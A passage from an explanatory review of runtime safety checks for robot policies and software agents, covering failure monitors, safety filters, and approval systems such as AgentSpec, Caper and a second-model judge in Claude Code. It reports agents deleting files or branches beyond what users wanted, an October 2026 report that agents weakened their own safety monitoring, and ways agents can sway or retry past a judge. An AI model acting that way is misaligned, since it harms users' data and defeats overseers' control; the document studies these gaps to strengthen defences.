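| Progress probe | Internal features | 19% | 64% | 0.03 ms |
| SAFE, simpler version | Internal features | 8% | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| SAFE, version with memory | Internal features | 37% | 72% | 0.18 ms |
| Robometer, as released | Images | 8% | 33% | 550 ms |
| Robometer, further trained on these tasks | Images | 34% | 72% | 550 ms |

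The best monitor missed 23 percent of failures. With further training, Robometer roughly matched the internal monitors, but each reading took half a second, long enough for a robot arm to drop a cup.

On unseen tasks, a monitor's performance depended more on what it was designed to detect than on whether it used images or the policy's internal features. AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.67 for a monitor that flags unusual images, and from 0.90 to 0.63 for one that flags unusual internal features. A new task looks unusual even when it is going well. The progress probe stayed at about 0.90, and the simpler version of SAFE fell only from 0.93 to 0.90.

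The results on a real arm were less clear. When the robot poured coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26, worse than guessing, perhaps because a few spilled beans hardly changed the features. But a probe trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on the same pouring attempts. With about ten failures per task, these scores are too noisy to rank the monitors.

### Adding a sensor the policy lacks

SAFE, ReAP and the progress probe all depend on the policy's own cameras. A second model may correct a misreading of an image, but it cannot recover information that the image lacks.

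*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) compares two spill monitors for a Franka arm that tilted an opaque bottle, either empty or filled with rice. The arm's policy had learned the movement from camera images. One monitor likewise used camera images to predict spills, while the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger. Both predicted 16 steps ahead and switched to a fallback action if the predicted chance of a spill was too high. Each monitor's threshold was set using 50 recorded spills so that the monitor would miss about 12 percent of spills.

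| | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a spill that triggered the fallback | 2% | 24% |
| Full bottle: spills missed | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: harmless movements stopped | 82% | 40% |

Each rate comes from 50 trials. The camera-only monitor stopped 86 percent of pours from a full bottle and 82 percent from an empty one. It barely distinguished the two, and prevented spills by stopping most pours. The touch sensor halved the false stops without allowing more spills.

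In a second experiment, the arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax passed 72 °C. A safety system with an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one with only an ordinary camera left it on the hotplate in 85 percent of trials. A third system, which had no infrared camera but was trained to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, also lifted the pan every time, but earlier and at more variable temperatures than the system with the infrared camera. It had learned to lift the pan but still could not detect the right moment to do so. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) states that, in general, a camera-only system can copy the decisions of a better-informed one only if those decisions can be inferred from the images.

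Kim and colleagues tested only the tasks they had trained on, and chose tasks in which the camera missed something important. Their results show how much a sensor can add in such cases, but not how common they are.

### Internal signals or separate sensing

Reading a policy's features takes little computation, and they reflect what the robot is trying to do. This helps because a hand opening above a bin may be a success or a failure depending on the instruction. Bhardwaj and colleagues also found that a probe worked better on π0.5 than on its underlying general vision-language model, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.88, so training on robot actions seems to add information about how a task is going. But as the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes, engineers have to refit an internal monitor for each policy, while an external one can work across policies.

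According to the survey, internal features can also reveal a failure before it shows in the scene, but early alarms are hard to interpret. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor that used the raw features gave 29 to 38 percent of its alarms before the simulator registered the start of a failure, compared with 7 to 21 percent for one that used features linked to named concepts. Some of those early alarms may have detected a coming failure, and others may have been false alarms on attempts that later failed for a different reason.

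The main argument for separate sensing is that an internal monitor can inherit the policy's mistakes. If the policy treats an empty gripper as full, its features may indicate a successful grasp. But Gu and colleagues show two simulated attempts in which the policy missed its grasp and went on to the placing movement, and the monitor still raised an alarm. The features evidently contained signs of trouble that the policy had not acted on. Two examples cannot show how often a monitor catches mistakes that the policy misses, and the features could not have revealed whether the bottle was full if the camera images did not.

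A moderately accurate touch sensor may therefore add more protection than a better reading of the features, because it can shrink the blind spot that the monitor shares with the policy. But the monitor has to receive the new sensor's data separately from the policy. In *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), a thermal camera helped a robot find buried objects and tell hot bottles from cold ones, but the policy itself used the thermal images, so they improved the policy without providing an independent check on it.

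*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that using both kinds of monitor would catch more failures but could add false alarms. The rovers' checks carry the same risk of false alarms.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

An accurate alarm is useful only if the robot can act on it. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restarted simulated robots from saved moments 128,340 times to test different responses. Only 14 of one VLA's 66 failures included a moment from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused and backed away, raised the number to 34. In the other 32 failures, an alarm could have saved time but could not have made the attempt succeed.

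A few false alarms cancel that saving if the robot resets and starts again after every alarm. In 100 attempts by this VLA, about 14 failed, and each failure wasted about 0.23 of the time a reset takes. A perfect detector that stopped them all immediately would save the time of about 3.1 resets. A false alarm adds about 1.3 resets of time, because the robot has to reset and repeat an attempt that would have succeeded. The benefit therefore disappears after 2.4 false alarms, or 2.8 percent of the 86 successful attempts. Across the two VLAs and different alarm times, this break-even rate was between 2.0 and 3.3 percent.

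One real monitor, which measured how much π0.5's proposed movements varied, kept false alarms to 2.3 percent. That was within the limit for a perfect detector, but by the researchers' estimate the monitor still did more harm than good. Other monitors exceeded the 5 percent false-alarm rate their thresholds were meant to give. One that watched for a lack of progress gave about 7 percent, and a SAFE-style monitor gave 26.5 percent on tasks left out of its training. Newer methods may transfer better. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) reports that its limits on missed failures and false alarms held on unseen tasks in up to 86 percent of runs, compared with at most 21 percent for earlier methods.

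Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues counted only lost time, because every failure in their simulations was a time-out that broke nothing. If a failure would spill hot wax, preventing it is worth many more false alarms. The same robot therefore needs different thresholds for the two kinds of failure.

### A filter that changes the action

Instead of raising an alarm, a safety filter corrects the action. It needs a set of safe states and a test of whether the next action keeps the robot inside that set. If the action fails the test, the filter makes the smallest change that passes, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes:

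executed action = the action u that minimises ‖u − proposed action‖², among the actions that pass the test

A Simplex switch, by contrast, hands control to the backup completely.

Consider a robot driving straight at a wall. A state is safe only if the robot can still stop in time, so a robot that has not yet hit the wall may already be in an unsafe state. At distance d and speed v, with maximum braking b, the state is safe if

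d ≥ v² / (2 × b)

If the robot applies acceleration a for a short time t, it must still be able to stop afterwards:

d − v × t − ½ × a × t² ≥ (v + a × t)² / (2 × b)

Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, can brake at 2 m/s² and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. Its policy proposes speeding up at 1 m/s².

| Distance to wall | Does the proposal pass? | Acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | Yes | +1.00 m/s² |
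| 0.38 m | No | +0.53 m/s² |
| 0.30 m | No | −0.95 m/s² |
| 0.25 m | No | −2.00 m/s² (full braking) |

Full braking passes the test from every safe state, so the filter always has an action available. The robot never hits the wall if it starts in a safe state and the model is right.

If a robot moving at 1 m/s starts braking 0.25 m from a wall, and a slippery floor limits its braking to 1.5 m/s², it will hit the wall at 0.5 m/s. But engineers can measure braking on different floors, put a lower value into the formula and calculate how much protection that adds.

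### Learning the safe set from images

No simple formula predicts when an open bag of sweets will spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore learned the safe set from images. They distinguish the failure set, in which sweets have already spilled, from the larger unsafe set, from which a spill will follow whatever the robot does. Both come from a value V:

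V(state) = the smaller of the safety margin now and the best V that any next action can reach

A negative V means failure is unavoidable. For the wall, the safety margin is the distance to it, and V is d − v² / (2 × b), which gives the same test as before.

For the bag, the researchers had to learn every part of this calculation from data. They recorded 1,300 movements, including 150 lifts that spilled sweets, and labelled the images by hand. They then trained a model to predict how the scene changes after each action, a classifier to recognise spills, and V. The filter predicts one step ahead and, if V falls too low, replaces the policy's action with the one it rates safest, without looking for the smallest change.

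The team then tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in four with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter did not worsen the results of a good policy, which lost one sweet in 15 lifts with or without it.

The filter also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. With one kind, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. The researchers suspect that the filter recognised the bag but mispredicted how it would move. That error would be like overestimating the brakes in the wall example, except that the learned model has no single number that can be measured and corrected.

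Missing data can also cause false stops. Nakamura and colleagues trained a filter for a simulated car on examples with no right turns. The filter then classified a state as unsafe if turning right was the only way to avoid a crash.

They write that even a perfectly solved filter can only try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". The bag policy and its filter both relied on camera images, so the filter could miss the same things as the policy.

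### Training with the filter switched on

A policy trained without a safety filter may keep proposing unsafe actions and lose time to corrections once a filter is added. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with the filter on need not limit the policy's final performance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), a planner for a drifting car learned faster and earned higher rewards with a filter than without one. The filter corrected the planner heavily at first and much less later, so the planner had begun to propose safer actions.

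Whether a policy learns to act safely or to rely on the safety layer depends on what the training rewards. When the robot in the wall example is 0.25 m from the wall, it brakes fully whether the policy proposes speeding up or braking fully. If the reward depends only on what the robot then does, both proposals earn the same reward, so training does not favor braking.

*FAITH* (2026) trains policies in this way, with no safety term in the reward, and deploys each policy with the filter it relies on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also builds in this reliance by training policies to "cooperate with the filter" and requiring the same filter in operation as in training.

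*CBF-RL* (2025) takes the opposite approach. During training, it filters unsafe actions and rewards the policy for proposing safer ones. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter, so a policy can learn to respect limits by itself, at least in conditions like these. But removing the filter also removes its protection against mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so it is safer to train the policy this way and keep the filter on.

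Engineers can measure how much a policy relies on its filter by running it with and without the filter, in simulation or with nothing breakable nearby, and counting the violations. If the count rises sharply without the filter, a filter fault should stop the robot instead of leaving the policy in control.

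## Software agents: checking an action when there is no terrain to measure

A robot's safety filter can calculate from distance and speed whether the robot can still stop. There is no similar quantity to measure for a software agent, which is a language model that runs commands or changes records through other programs. The command to delete a folder looks much the same whether the folder holds temporary files or ten years of accounts. A check on that command needs facts about the files and some idea of what the user wanted.

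### Rules that run before the action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a test and a response. The trigger is an event, such as an agent preparing to run Python code or transfer money. If every condition in the test is true, AgentSpec carries out the response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action or make the model reconsider its plan.

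Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clean up a project, and the agent writes code that deletes a folder called "build". A deletion rule would work as follows:

1. The agent submits its code, and AgentSpec pauses it before it runs.
2. The test searches the code for a destructive command, such as "rm", and finds one.
3. AgentSpec shows the user the proposed action and asks whether to continue.
4. If the user agrees, the code runs. If not, the agent's task ends.

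The team tried AgentSpec on 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, with one handwritten rule per category. The agent produced code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two categories the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91 percent of the programs (333 of 364). The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

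The deletion rule itself went untested. In the category for deleting sensitive files, the agent wrote no code for any of the 30 instructions.

The team also tested an agent that controls a household robot. The rules stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. For the coding agent, checking a rule's conditions took about 3 milliseconds, while an average run took 25 seconds. A rule that asks the user takes as long as the user takes to respond.

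These results probably overstate how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a tenth of the examples caught 87 percent of the remaining risky code, but some protected only the files named in those examples.

### What a check can read and what it must infer

AgentSpec's tests for code check the program's text, which may not show what the program will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary files. It runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile lists under "clean". In one of their two example projects it deletes the build folder, and in the other it deletes the source code and the project's entire history. A test that searches the command for "rm" would allow it in both projects.

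A check could find most of the missing facts on the computer itself.

| Question about a deletion | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which folder does the path lead to? | File system |
| Does the agent have permission to delete it? | File permissions |
| Is there another copy? | Backups and version control |
| What else will the command change? | A trial run on a copy |
| Did the user want these files gone? | Only by inference from what the user said |

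An agent's permission to take an action is weak evidence that the user wanted it, because the agent often works through the user's own account, which can delete almost everything the user owns. A backup does not show what the user wanted either, but it makes a wrong guess much less harmful.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The branches existed and the agent had access to them, but those facts did not establish that the user wanted them deleted. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

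### Reading the system instead of the agent's account

An agent can be wrong about the files in ways that a direct check would reveal. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, a product manager reported that Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if the folder existed. It then moved files to that location, overwriting all but one of them. Looking for the folder would have been enough to stop the moves, which a check that relied on the agent's account would have approved.

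Users can also supply false information. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, put small read-only checks between a customer-service agent and a simulated airline's database. In one task, the user lies to obtain a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The check looked up the booking, so its result did not depend on what the user said. Agents with the checks handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

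The effects of a shell command may depend on other files, so Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, runs the command first and judges it afterwards. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command reads and changes and which connections it attempts. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the result if the model approves it; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason for the refusal.

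To test this, the team made 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a project tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They then gave one judge model different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence for the judge | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins with a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 71.6% | None |
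| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without observed effects, the judge prevented harm largely by refusing commands in general, much as the camera-only spill monitor stopped most pours. Predicting the effects reduced harm further but did not reduce false stops, because it was still uncertain what the tool would do. Observing the effects nearly eliminated false stops but allowed slightly more harm than predicting them did.

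The check still depends on how well the judge can interpret the evidence. With a weaker model as judge, showing it the observed effects cut false stops from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent. Another system, YoloFS, leaves the judging to the agent itself. It runs each command and shows the agent a summary of the changes, which the agent can undo. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm.

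On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, harm fell from 19.7 percent without approval to 6.7 percent with Caper. The best of six other systems reduced it to 14.8 percent. Caper's judge typically took 3.2 seconds per command, and the snapshot added about half a second if the command was allowed. That is more than a thousand times as long as an AgentSpec test, and nearly all of it is the language model's decision time.

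A trial run has limits too. Restoring a snapshot cannot recall an email or reverse a payment, so Caper cuts off the network. The trial can also miss harm, because a program may behave differently on another day or set up something harmful that runs later.

### Written rules or a second model

Written rules work best when the facts they check are in a database. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turned an airline's written policy into automatic rules that take facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims. The share of the agent's record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. The rules took microseconds to apply. When a language model instead read the conversation before each change, the simulations took 74 percent longer.

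A rule can be wrong even when it is applied perfectly. Yu and colleagues drafted their rules with a language model, which turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked the tools needed for authentication. Automatic tests repaired or rejected 37 percent of the airline drafts for such faults. Reddy and colleagues wrote their rules by hand. Their cancellation rule was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but their baggage rule, which used the same database, was wrong in 40 of 42 blocks.

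Strict permissions can also stop useful work. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against attackers who tried to plant instructions. Its rules cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but the agents' success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, mainly because the researchers had given the agents read-only permission. In telecom, where the harmless tasks needed no changes to records, the agents' success rate hardly changed.

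A second language model can check requests that no rule anticipated. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has a mode in which a second model allows or blocks each risky action. In Anthropic's first tests, this model blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

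People may catch fewer dangerous commands than the judge does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while the judge blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own files, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

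Wu and colleagues ran the same mode with an OpenAI model as the judge, and 62.7 percent of their dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The difference from Anthropic's result is understandable, because the testers' commands were openly dangerous, while Wu and colleagues hid the danger inside a tool. Anthropic has since begun to give its judge some direct readings. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the judge now receives the project's version-control list of unsaved changes.

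A language model used as a judge can also ignore good evidence. Sankar and colleagues used one to look for policy violations that their rules had let through. It flagged 18 activations of mobile roaming, which the rules had allowed because the customer's phone was abroad.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The evidence suggests that using a different company's model as the judge only partly avoids shared blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so better models may check one another less independently.

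Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean identical errors. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. If two judges each miss a share p of dangerous actions, and their errors have correlation r, then

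share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

| Each judge misses | Both miss, if errors are independent | Both miss, if the correlation is 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 35 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 |

The second judge still helps, but with good judges the protection is more than 20 times weaker than independence would suggest.

Changing the type of model may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised model that grades work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the specialised model's confident errors, even when given more computing effort. Some of those "errors" may reflect disagreement among the human graders who supplied the correct answers. All three studies concern answering questions or grading, so errors could be more or less correlated among judges that approve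 an agent's actions.

Like robot monitors that share a camera, models that read the same text all miss whatever it leaves out. On the 682 coding tasks, Wu and colleagues tested five systems that judged commands from text, using models from several developers. With each system, harm still occurred in between 14.8 and 18.8 percent of tasks. For effects that the text doesn't show, a trial run is likely to add more protection than another model reading the same text.

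### When the files change after the check

Unlike the rocks on Mars, files, bookings and web pages can change while an agent is deciding what to do. Security researchers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to language-model agents. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that a page remains live while a browser agent interprets it and chooses an action. A button may have moved or changed its purpose by the time the agent clicks.

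An agent's own actions can make an earlier check out of date. Suppose a check approves deleting a folder called "old" because it contains only temporary files. The agent then tidies up by moving some draft reports into "old", and deletes the folder, relying on the earlier approval. Each step looks reasonable, but the reports are deleted without having been checked.

*Atomicity for Agents* recommends checking for relevant changes immediately before the action, which shortens the gap between check and action but does not eliminate it. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes and merged tools reduced such faults from 12 to 8 percent of agents' runs on a set of 66 tasks.

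A more reliable method is to tie each approval to the state that the check examined. Sankar and colleagues tie the user's consent to one specific action and one version of the relevant records, and the agent can use that consent only once. In the folder example, moving the reports would cancel the approval. Their system also records an action before starting it, so an agent that gets no reply to a refund request cannot simply issue a second one.

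Caper avoids the gap for changes inside the workspace because the judge assesses the same run that Caper keeps. A rover cannot do this because it cannot drive over a rock, inspect the result and then undo the drive.

### When the agent can reach the check

Engineers on Earth chose the settings for the rovers' hazard checks, but an agent with access to a computer may be able to change its own check. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

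Even a mathematically proven check can fail if the agent can bypass or interfere with it. Sankar and colleagues proved that their software allows an action only if it satisfies the written rules. This protects the records only if every important action passes through the software and the software receives accurate facts. Wu and colleagues likewise assume that the agent cannot interfere with the judge, the snapshots or the boundary around the workspace.

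Anthropic's judge is instructed to block changes to the agent's own permission settings. This is useful, but it leaves the judge's protection dependent on its own decisions, which are sometimes wrong. It is safer to run the check under a separate account and store its rules where the agent has no write permission. The operating system then blocks the change even if the judge fails to flag it. The drawback is that a person has to make any legitimate changes to the rules.

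An agent can also influence a model judge through what it writes. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's own messages and tool results before the judge reads the record, leaving the user's messages and the proposed actions. In Anthropic's tests, the judge performed better without the removed text, but it also lost useful information. If an agent proposes to cancel a particular job, for example, the judge cannot check whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

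Repeated attempts can also get an unsafe action past the judge, as they can with a rover's path check. Claude Code limits these attempts by returning the decision to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.
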